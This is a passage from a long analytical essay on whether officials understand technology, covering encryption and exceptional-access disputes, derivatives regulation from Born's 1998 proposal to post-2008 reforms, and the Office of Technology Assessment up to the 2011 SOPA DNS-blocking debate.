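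In this case the government made the false technical claim when it told the court that only Apple could help. The day before a hearing in March, it announced that it might have another way in, and a week later it had opened the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI unit behind the request had not properly consulted colleagues who specialised in hacking devices, and that a contractor working with those colleagues had been about 90 percent of the way to a solution. The inspector general did not find that the FBI had lied to Congress, but the FBI had a poor understanding of its own abilities. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the FBI had also overstated the number of locked phones, claiming nearly 7,800 when the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

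### From the cipher to the app

In July 2017 a journalist asked Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, whether the laws of mathematics would defeat his plans for encrypted messages. He replied that those laws were "very commendable", but that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The remark became the standard example of a politician who does not understand the technology. It was a silly answer, but he may have meant only that companies must obey the law whatever they have built.

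The Act Australia's parliament passed in December 2018 was more careful. Agencies can order a company to build new ways to help them, but they cannot require a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced only into a particular person's device does not count. The drafters evidently knew of the objection about spare keys. A company that receives an order can ask for an assessment by a retired judge and a technical expert with security clearance. Critics replied that nobody could tell what a "class of technology" was, or how a company could weaken one phone without creating a tool that worked on the rest.

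In November 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical staff at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, a proposal of the kind *Keys Under Doormats* had asked for. A messaging company usually tells each phone which public keys belong to a conversation, so it could leave the encryption alone, quietly add a police key to a chat and stop the app from telling anyone. Levy and Robinson compared this with the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. They also expected the details of any scheme to become public, and did not think that criminals would simply move to another service, as Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

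Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of organisations and experts replied in an open letter in May 2019. They accepted that the proposal would leave the cipher untouched, but argued that privacy also depends on the app telling users truthfully who is in the conversation. To hide the police, they said, a company would have to write an app that could deceive its users, and everyone would have that app, including people no court had named. Levy described the proposal as a hypothetical starting point, and the government has never publicly adopted it. Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, thanked the two officials for offering something specific, though she thought it was dangerous.

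Ray Ozzie, a former software chief at Microsoft who had sat on the 1996 panel, also proposed a design in 2018. Police who had seized a phone would send a code from its screen to the manufacturer, which would return the passcode. The computer scientist Eran Tromer soon found that a criminal could rig a phone to display the code from someone else's phone, so that the police would unknowingly unlock the victim's phone for the criminal.

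### Scanning before encryption

Governments worried about child abuse images have turned to client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. The simplest kind compares the picture with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching program from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

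Scanning for images that nobody has catalogued is much harder, because abuse images are rare among all the pictures people send. Suppose a service carries a billion pictures a day and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are illegal. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one legal picture in 1,000 would find 900 illegal pictures and flag about a million innocent ones. Matching against known images produces far fewer errors, so this objection is weak against it. But the phone still has to check private pictures against a list its owner cannot see, and a government could add other things to the list.

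#### Britain

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a power that might apply to encrypted messages. According to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse content, or make its best efforts to develop technology against child abuse content. Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave the country rather than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

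Both sides presented this as a success, and the government insisted that its policy had not changed. The condition may protect encryption less than it seems to. The standards that ministers must approve concern accuracy, and a tool could recognise abuse images very accurately and still leave a security hole in every phone. Ofcom must consider privacy before it issues a notice, but that leaves the decision to its judgement.

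Ofcom has moved slowly. Its consultation closed in March 2025, and in its annual report for that year it promised advice on the accreditation standards in spring 2026. It sent the advice to ministers on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued advice to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. In June, Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom still listed the standards among the functions it was setting up (*Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, 2026).

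The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, can secretly order a company to change its services to help investigators. Such an order is called a technical capability notice and is issued under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Schneier 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). Apple received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025.

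For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for cases about surveillance, ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* that the government could not keep the notice's existence secret. The ruling does not settle whether the notice is lawful. Martin reports that the tribunal will hear that question in the first half of 2027. The details of the notice are still secret, and people outside Britain could still switch the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

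After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. Apple could technically do this. It already holds the keys for iCloud customers who never switched the feature on, and it could hold them for everyone in Britain. But the episode supports the central claim of *Keys Under Doormats*, that a company cannot keep this access for the police and also keep the data out of reach of anyone who breaks into the company. Apple chose to give British customers the weaker protection.

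#### The European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed that authorities should be able to order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to detect child abuse images and grooming. In September 2025 about 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against a later draft, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. That draft covered only images and web links. The letter says on-device detection "inherently undermines the protections that end-to-end encryption is designed to guarantee", as quoted in *'Danger to Democracy'* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

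EU governments agreed that November to drop compulsory detection and keep voluntary scanning, as CADE Project's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reported. By June 2026, negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament had provisionally agreed that the law would not require anyone to decrypt messages or create access to end-to-end encrypted data, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

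A separate temporary law allows companies to scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the Parliament refused to extend it. In July the EU revived it until April 2028 and exempted end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

At the start of December 2026 the permanent law was still unsettled. The Parliament wanted searches of specific users with prior approval, while at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), another anoni.net digest. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that the German Bar Association had warned about a new proposal by Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side.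 The proposal would remove the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and the association feared that companies could then scan on the device.

Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter of protest, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, warned the Irish government that delay put children at risk, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

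### When "impossible" meant "costly"

Officials have often replied that technologists say "impossible" when they mean "expensive" or "a bad idea". They are sometimes right. Apple could have written the software for the San Bernardino phone. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that a White House working group had found four technically feasible ways into encrypted devices, though each had drawbacks. Billions of people also use email and cloud storage whose providers hold the keys, and most seem content with the risk.

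As a matter of logic, a government contradicts itself if it promises that only the sender and the recipient can read a message and that the police can read it too. The claim that nobody can build police access without adding risk is an engineering judgement, and the record since Clipper supports it well. The claim that the risk is never worth taking is about values, and cryptographers have no special authority on it.

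Encryption also makes child abuse harder to detect. Reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling reports, but the clearing house also blamed the spread of end-to-end encryption. Encryption is not the only obstacle. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that Spain's representative in the EU negotiations cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok, a public platform where videos can be found without exceptional access.

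### Did cryptographers inside government make a difference?

Government experts seem to have changed the designs more than the aim. NSA staff gave Clipper a good cipher but left a weak check in it, and their expertise did not lead the White House to ask whether people would buy the chip. At GCHQ, Levy and Robinson made the British discussion more precise by moving it from stores of keys to the app, but they were still looking for a way to access encrypted communications. In the United States, the working group's findings may have had more effect. Comey told the Senate in October 2015 that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. The group's misgivings are a plausible reason, as is opposition from industry.

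Part of the problem is that the cryptographers at the NSA and GCHQ work for agencies that benefit from access, since both agencies break into other people's communications as well as protecting their own countries'. Some officials spoke more freely after they left. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, co-wrote an article in 2015 defending widespread encryption, and Robert Hannigan, who had just stepped down as director of GCHQ, said in 2017 that he did not favour building in back doors. Both may have had a commercial interest, since former officials often go to work in the security industry. CISA, which defends networks and does not collect intelligence, advised senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, after Chinese hackers broke into telephone companies.

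### The four questions

The objectors have a stronger case on encryption than in any other dispute over whether officials understand a technology, because at their best they named flaws that other people could check. Anyone with the expertise could test whether Blaze's and Tromer's attacks worked. The signatories of the open letter to GCHQ could say exactly which part of a messaging app would have to deceive its user. Slogans about the laws of mathematics are much weaker, because they confuse what cannot be done with what should not be done.

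The specific objections were mostly true. The main exception was the suspicion about Skipjack. Forecasts that companies would pull out of Britain have not come true so far, but the Online Safety Act's scanning power has not yet been used.

More technical knowledge would have fixed Clipper's weak checksum, and might have kept the FBI out of court in 2016. It would probably not have stopped the notice to Apple. The Home Office has GCHQ to advise it, and it publicly defends the notice by citing what a judge may authorise, without claiming that access is free of risk. People who oppose the notice need to argue that it makes the wrong trade-off, because ministers would not change their minds if they were taught cryptography.

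Much of the knowledge came from academics with nothing to sell, but some came from companies such as Apple and WhatsApp, which advertise privacy and whose business would be hurt by a rule against it. Blaze's result was unusual because it went against the commercial interest of his employer, AT&T, which made the Clipper telephone. He could produce it because he had a prototype to test. Nobody outside the government and Apple can test the British notice in the same way while its contents remain secret.

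## Financial derivatives and complex trading, 1994 to 2013

American financial regulators in the 1990s had economists and lawyers but very little information about the private trade in derivatives, which was growing faster than almost anything else in finance. When one regulator proposed to find out more, most of the complaints that she did not understand the market came from other regulators.

### How a swap works, and why outsiders cannot see the risk

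A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. Others trade over the counter, directly between two parties, and each party risks the other not paying.

Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a rate that follows the market and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to an interest-rate swap with a bank. Each year the company owes the bank 5 percent of $100 million, and the bank owes the company the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 7 percent, the bank pays the difference of $2 million, and the company's loan costs it 5 percent overall. If the market rate is 3 percent, the company pays the bank $2 million. The $100 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands.

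The notional amount is therefore a poor measure of the risk. If rates settle at 7 percent with five years to run, the swap is worth about $8 million to the company, the present value of five payments of $2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, put the notional amount of the main types of swap and interest-rate option at $28.7 trillion in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), and their market value at about 3 percent of that.

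Now suppose the bank protects itself by making the opposite swap with a hedge fund. The bank then gains from the fund whatever it loses to the company. But if the fund fails, the bank still owes the company $8 million and receives nothing from the fund. A supervisor who looks at the bank's net position will see zero. To see the danger, the supervisor would need to know what the fund owes everyone else, which the bank doesn't know either.

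A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer might pay $1 million a year for protection on $100 million of bonds. If the borrower defaults and the bonds are then worth 40 percent of their face value, the seller pays $60 million. Many of these contracts also require the seller to hand over cash as security when the bonds lose value or the seller's own credit rating falls, so the seller can run out of money before any bond defaults.

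Some customers had already misjudged simpler risks. In 1994 Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings lost heavily on derivatives that Bankers Trust had sold them, and both sued. The CFTC's former chair recalled in Kirk's 2009 television documentary *The Warning* that the agency found out about the affair only because of the lawsuits.

### The objections of 1998

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996 after more than 20 years of practising derivatives law. Her agency had more than 540 staff, including 41 economists and 164 lawyers, according to Government Executive's *Commodity Clash* (1997). The agency had exempted most swaps between large firms from its rules in 1993. Born wanted to know whether the exemption still made sense, since the market had more than doubled.

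She raised the idea in April 1998 at the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, where the CFTC met the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes handwritten notes of the meeting, which may not be verbatim. They record Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary and a former head of Goldman Sachs, telling Born that the "financial community" was "petrified", and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, worrying that the business might move to London. They also record Rubin saying that he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing, only with its approach.

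On 7 May the CFTC published a concept release, which an agency uses to ask questions before proposing rules. The CFTC asked whether swaps dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether some existing restrictions could be lifted. The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind" and that new restrictions would apply only to future contracts. The same day Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, announced "grave concerns" about the release and questioned the CFTC's authority over swaps. In June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making rules on swaps while the Working Group studied them.

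Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, gave the reasons in July. One was a specific technical objection about law:

1. American law required futures contracts to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them.
2. A 1982 agreement between the CFTC and the SEC, which Congress had written into law, left the CFTC unable to exempt futures on most company shares and bonds.
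3. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if many of them were legally futures.
4. If they were, existing swaps on company shares and bonds might be illegal, and a party that was losing money could refuse to pay.

Anyone could check this argument, and it had some force. John D. Hawke, Jr., Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance, told the House banking committee that regulators had lived with the ambiguity for ten years by agreeing not to settle it. The CFTC replied, correctly, that its release left every existing exemption in place, but that assurance could not bind a judge.

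Summers also forecast economic harm, but the evidence for it was thin. He said that dealers had "reportedly" begun to pull back from farm businesses, and that a software company was "said to have" chosen Britain. Hawke cited the swap dealers' own trade association for the claim that a similar scare a decade earlier had driven business abroad. The world market in over-the-counter derivatives nevertheless grew by 11 percent in the second half of 1998, according to figures in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). Those figures are global, so they do not rule out a move to London. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, wrote in an email at the time that by the logic of the argument about economic harm, the government could never discuss regulating any market.

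Summers's third reason was that swaps needed little oversight because the parties were large institutions "eminently capable of protecting themselves". Congress could not check this claim about who understood the market, because nobody collected the data needed to test it.

The attack on Born's competence took place mostly in private, so the accounts of it are second-hand. In Kirk's documentary, the journalist Timothy O'Brien says that senior officials told the press and Congress she lacked a clear understanding of the products. The writer Ron Suskind says that Summers told her, in effect, that she didn't get it. Her colleague Michael Greenberger remembers her describing a phone call in which Summers said that she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War, and that 13 bankers in his office had told him so.

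In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) turned the complaint about expertise against the Working Group, to which the Treasury wanted to give the study. She said it had "no budget, no staff and little expertise in derivatives market regulation". She also quoted Greenspan, who had said on 7 May, the day of the joint statement, that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested".

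### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

Within weeks of the hearings, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day, although the maximum daily loss calculated with its models was about $35 million. The losses began when Russia defaulted in August 1998. The fund's partners included two Nobel Prize winners in economics and a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and it had used about $5 billion of capital to support more than $1 trillion in derivatives. In September the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to put in $3.6 billion. Each bank had lent to the fund without knowing how much the fund owed the others.

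These people clearly understood derivatives. Greenspan concluded that no supervisor could "prevent people from making dumb mistakes". In October, after seeing the kind of failure Born had worried about, Congress froze her agency's rulemaking on swaps for six months. Born left the agency in June 1999.

The Working Group, which now included a new CFTC chairman, issued a unanimous report that November. It advised Congress to exclude swaps between "sophisticated counterparties" from the futures law, except swaps on commodities with limited supplies, such as farm products. It also wanted any clearing house that handled swaps to have a regulator, and it warned that other rules might be needed later. Williams (1999) wrote in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, an internal White House memo, that nearly all the agencies' differences had been "resolved or smoothed over".

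Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The act made swap contracts enforceable, which answered the Treasury's legal objection, but it also kept federal and state regulators almost entirely out of the market. Lawmakers could have declared every existing swap valid and still required dealers to report their trades.

### AIG and the argument over blame

A London-based unit of American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps. By 2007 it had promised to cover losses on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities. Insurers must hold reserves against the policies they sell, but no regulator required AIG to hold any against these swaps. The 2000 Act had stopped the American states, which regulate insurance, from treating the swaps as insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

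When house prices fell, the securities lost value and AIG's customers demanded more cash as collateral than the company could find. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve stepped in, fearing that AIG's collapse would bring down the firms it owed money to. The government's commitment eventually reached $182.3 billion. By December 2012 the government had recovered all of it plus $22.7 billion (Treasury Department, *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*, 2012), though nobody could have counted on that gain in 2008.

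In October 2008, a House committee asked Greenspan whether he had been wrong to trust markets to regulate themselves. He said he had "found a flaw" in the model he had used to understand the world for 40 years. Levitt changed his mind about Born and praised her.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in January 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act a key turning point. It found that credit default swaps had helped sell risky mortgage securities by insuring them and had let investors place many bets on the same mortgages, and that millions of contracts nobody could see had made the panic worse. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out who would lose money on the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Born was a member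 of the commission, and its four Republican members dissented.

One of them, Peter Wallison, wrote that the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause, and blamed government housing policy, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported. The economist René Stulz also defended the swaps. In *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2010), he argued that the market had worked well through much of the first year of the crisis, and blamed falling house prices and firms that had borrowed too much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Lehman all failed before AIG did, and that dealers settled the swaps on Lehman's debt without disrupting markets. AIG had also lost billions by lending out its insurers' securities and investing the proceeds in mortgages.

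Much of this is right. The losses began with mortgages, and the commission called the collapse of the housing bubble the spark. But the Lehman settlement came weeks after the government had put its money behind AIG, so it is not evidence of how the market would have coped alone. On balance, derivatives did not start the crisis, but they made parts of it larger and much harder to see. It is impossible to know whether Born's questions would have led to rules that stopped AIG, but her release did include questions about capital and reporting, which AIG's swaps lacked.

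### Complexity as a choice

The complaint that officials don't understand a product assumes that the product has to be hard to understand. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée tested this assumption on structured products, investments that banks sell to households with returns set by a formula linked to, say, a share index. In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), they used software to read the descriptions of 55,000 products sold in Europe between 2002 and 2010, and counted the features in each formula. A simple product might pay half of any rise in the index. A more complex one might pay 8 percent a year unless the index falls by more than 30 percent, in which case the investor takes the loss.

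More complex products advertised higher returns and carried more risk. For a smaller group of products, the two economists also calculated what each was worth on the day of sale, and found that the bank's profit margin rose with complexity. Banks also issued more of these products when interest rates were low and savers wanted better returns. The link between complexity and margin is a correlation, and some complicated formulas may suit some savers. But if banks added complexity only to tailor investments to people's needs, there would be little reason for their margins to rise with it.

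The sellers also did not always understand what they had. The inquiry commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of their own swaps, and that Merrill Lynch's leaders were surprised by how many supposedly safe mortgage securities the firm held. A CFTC official later said the belief that expert dealers would discipline themselves had "proved to be false".

### Borrowing the banks' own models

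Regulators had meanwhile written rules that relied on the banks' understanding. From 1996 an international agreement let large banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. In 2004 the SEC made a similar offer to the big Wall Street investment banks, and five accepted. By the end of September 2008 all five had failed, sold themselves or become bank holding companies, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying that voluntary regulation did not work.

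The German evidence is more precise because it compares loans within the same banks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studied banks that moved their loans to internal models in stages. Loans under the new models had lower estimated default rates than loans still under the old rules, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the lenders knew about the risk and that the models they showed the regulator did not reflect it.

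By 2012, a trader nicknamed the London Whale had built up a huge position in credit derivatives at the London office of JPMorgan Chase, an American bank. In January of that year, the bank adopted a new model that cut the portfolio's reported risk by about half, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The bank told its main supervisor about the change, but a Senate investigation found that the supervisor asked no questions about it. The position eventually lost about $6 billion.

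### What the government built afterwards

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC and the SEC back the power over swaps that Congress had taken away, and required firms to report their trades. But regulators needed more than data to understand the trading. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said the reports were so poor that his staff could not find the London Whale's trades in them.

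#### Economists at the SEC

In September 2009 the SEC set up a division for economic and risk analysis, its first new division since 1972. It had about 150 staff later in the decade, which would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Early on, the division developed a method to screen for hedge funds whose reported returns looked too good for their stated strategies. The SEC announced four fraud cases from this work in December 2011, though its enforcement lawyers shared the credit.

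The SEC's economists may have mattered more in writing rules. In July 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholder voting because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. The following year the SEC gave its economists a formal role in drafting rules from the start. Companies can still argue in court that the agency does not understand the market, but the agency now has an economic analysis to present in response.

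#### The Office of Financial Research

Dodd-Frank also created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to collect data on the whole financial system. It can issue subpoenas, and a levy on large financial firms pays for it. At its largest it had about 200 staff and a budget of around $100 million a year, before the Treasury announced in 2018 that it would cut about a third of the staff.

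The Office of Financial Research's clearest achievement is helping to set up the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies each company in a financial contract worldwide. Without it, a supervisor adding up what Lehman owes a bank must first work out which of several thousand Lehman companies each contract refers to. The office's research has been less well received. Its 2013 study of asset managers drew heavy criticism from the industry and some members of Congress, and the council of regulators that had requested it did not go on to place those firms under special supervision.

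#### The stress tests

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors began to test whether the 19 largest American bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the test for about ten weeks. It relied partly on the banks' own forecasts. Supervisors compared these across banks and with their own loss estimates, and changed the ones that looked too optimistic. From 2012 the Federal Reserve published results from its own models.

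The supervisors estimated that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised their share without further government help. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino of the New York Federal Reserve later compared the results with share prices. They found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital but not by how much, so the test gave even professionals new information.

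A public model can also fail badly. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied the model that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used from 2002. The regulator had published the model in a detailed rule, never updated its estimates and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were passing the regulator's test until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. The Federal Reserve had an advantage in 2009 partly because it had people who were free to disbelieve the numbers.

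#### Watching the stock market

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several percent and recovered, all within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC needed almost five months to explain the "flash crash" because they had to assemble trading records from many different places. In January 2013 the SEC switched on MIDAS, a system that gathers about a billion records of orders and trades a day. Gregg Berman, a physicist who had worked in finance, led the small team that ran it. The contract reportedly cost $2.5 million.

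SEC staff used MIDAS data to reconstruct the events of 24 August 2015, when prices dropped at the opening bell and automatic pauses stopped trading in hundreds of securities. They published their account four months later. But MIDAS does not show who placed an order. In 2012 the SEC ordered a larger system that would, and brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

### Was the complaint about Born justified?

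The Treasury identified a specific rule and a specific error in its legal objection, and it was at least partly right, because the statute was unclear and the CFTC could not fix that alone. The complaint "You don't get it" was not specific, and it was wrong about Born, who knew derivatives law better than most of her critics and had asked about the features that later caused trouble. The forecasts that trading would move abroad were based on anecdotes, and Congress blocked the proposal before anyone could test them.

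More knowledge would have helped everybody in 1998, which was largely Born's point, but it might not have changed the decision. Greenspan said publicly that the market was untested and still opposed rules for it, because he believed firms' self-interest would control the risk. Rubin told the inquiry commission that he had not been against regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. A staff of economists would not have changed Greenspan's belief or the opposition Rubin described.

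Almost everything officials knew about swaps came from people who sold them. Summers cited conversations with "market participants", and even Born's figures for the size of the market came from a survey by the dealers' trade association. Rubin later joined Citigroup, which invites the charge that the industry had captured its regulators, although studies of regulators' careers in banking have more mixed findings. Regulators still partly depend on the industry for their newer tools. The SEC bought MIDAS from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, because few people outside that business knew how to build it.

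## Congress, internet companies and in-house technologists, 1972 to 2026

After the 2008 crisis, American financial regulators hired people who could check what the banks told them. Congress had set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The closure does not fully explain the foolish things members of Congress say about technology, though people have since blamed it for most of them. In the best-known case, experts were available and the committee did not call them.

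### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress who wanted a technical adviser worried more about the president's officials than about companies. Congress was voting money for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and most of the expert witnesses came from the agencies that wanted to spend it. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program", according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history. Representative Chuck Mosher said in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Both were admitting that Congress lacked expertise, as opponents of regulation say of legislators, and they concluded that it should hire technical advisers.

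Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give early warning of a technology's likely effects, good and bad. Six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, sat on its board. Its first annual budget was $2 million. By March 1995 it had about $22 million and 190 employees and was producing around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The law did not let it run laboratories, so it worked by collecting and testing other people's evidence. A typical report went like this:

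1. A committee chair asked for a study. The board could also ask for one, and so could the director after consulting the board.
2. OTA staff planned the work and hired contractors for the specialised parts.
3. A panel of outside experts and interested groups criticised the plan and the drafts, but did not have to agree with the result.
4. The office sent the report to Congress and the public at the same time.

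The report set out options and the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the National Academies, which advise the government on science, could not replace the office for this reason. Their panels usually agree on a recommendation, but many members of Congress would rather have a reliable account of the choices and decide for themselves.

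Few laws have a single cause, so the office's influence is hard to measure. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says that its reports only occasionally had a clear effect. The 1983 review of lie detectors may well be one that did. The Reagan administration wanted to use the machines more widely on federal employees, and a House committee asked the OTA whether they worked. The office found some evidence that they could help investigate a particular crime, but very little that they could screen a workforce. It also pointed out that screening would produce the most false accusations, because nearly everyone tested would be honest. (The same arithmetic applies to scanning private messages for abuse images.) In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff and job applicants, and supporters of the law cited the review.

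A 1984 paper on missile defence made enemies for the office. Its author, the physicist and future secretary of defence Ashton Carter, concluded that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. Scientists from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos laboratory disputed the paper's accuracy. The OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review it, and they told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and that some OTA staff wanted to discredit the programme, though it praised the office's quality control in the same paper. Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Carter's judgement has held up, since the United States never built such a shield.

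### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Ron Packard, who ran the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, argued that the OTA duplicated other bodies. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service both employed some scientists. Packard conceded that the OTA had "good, solid professionals" and said they could work for other agencies.

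Other critics said the office was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, recalled that reports too often came well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Many Republicans also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, who had controlled the House for as long as the office had existed.

Defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) replied that nobody else did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye said the GAO was made up of auditors and accountants, "not scientists". In *The OTA Legacy*, the office wrote that the GAO evaluated existing programmes, the Research Service answered questions quickly, and the OTA did the deeper technical studies. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving a smaller OTA into the Research Service for about $15 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee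 objected that the merger would harm the Research Service, and the final budget paid only for closing the OTA. It shut on 29 September 1995. The day before, Houghton thanked its staff on behalf of all the members (*In Memoriam*, 1995).

The complaint about speed was fair, though OTA staff also gave briefings and testified before their reports were finished. The complaint about duplication was weak, because the GAO did not have a large science team until 2019. Closing the office saved less than 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

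### The piracy bill of 2011

In October 2011 Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act. It targeted foreign websites that offered stolen films, music and goods and that American courts could not easily reach. Among other things, it would have let the government obtain court orders requiring American internet providers to block these sites through the domain name system (DNS).

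The domain name system translates a name such as senate.gov into the numerical address that computers use. Most people's computers get the address from a server run by their internet provider. Under the bill, that server would stop giving out the addresses of blocked sites.

Five network engineers had already, in May 2011, raised two main objections to a similar Senate bill in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011).

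One concerned DNSSEC, a security upgrade that the American government had been promoting for years. Criminals can forge an answer from the domain name system and send someone who types in a bank's address to a fake page. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name digitally signs the answer, so that the user's software can reject a forgery. The Senate bill told providers to redirect users to a government notice, but a provider cannot sign an answer for a site it does not own, so the software would reject the redirect as a forgery. If the provider gave no answer instead, the software could not distinguish a court-ordered block from an attack. Programmers might then let the software accept unsigned answers when a lookup failed, and criminals could exploit this by making lookups fail.

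The other objection was that blocking would hardly work. A blocked site stays online, and anyone can reach it by changing one setting on their computer to use a foreign server. The engineers pointed out that after American officials seized rojadirecta.com, its replacement in Spain soon had similar traffic. People who switched to unknown foreign servers to watch free films would also be trusting those servers to direct them to their bank's website.

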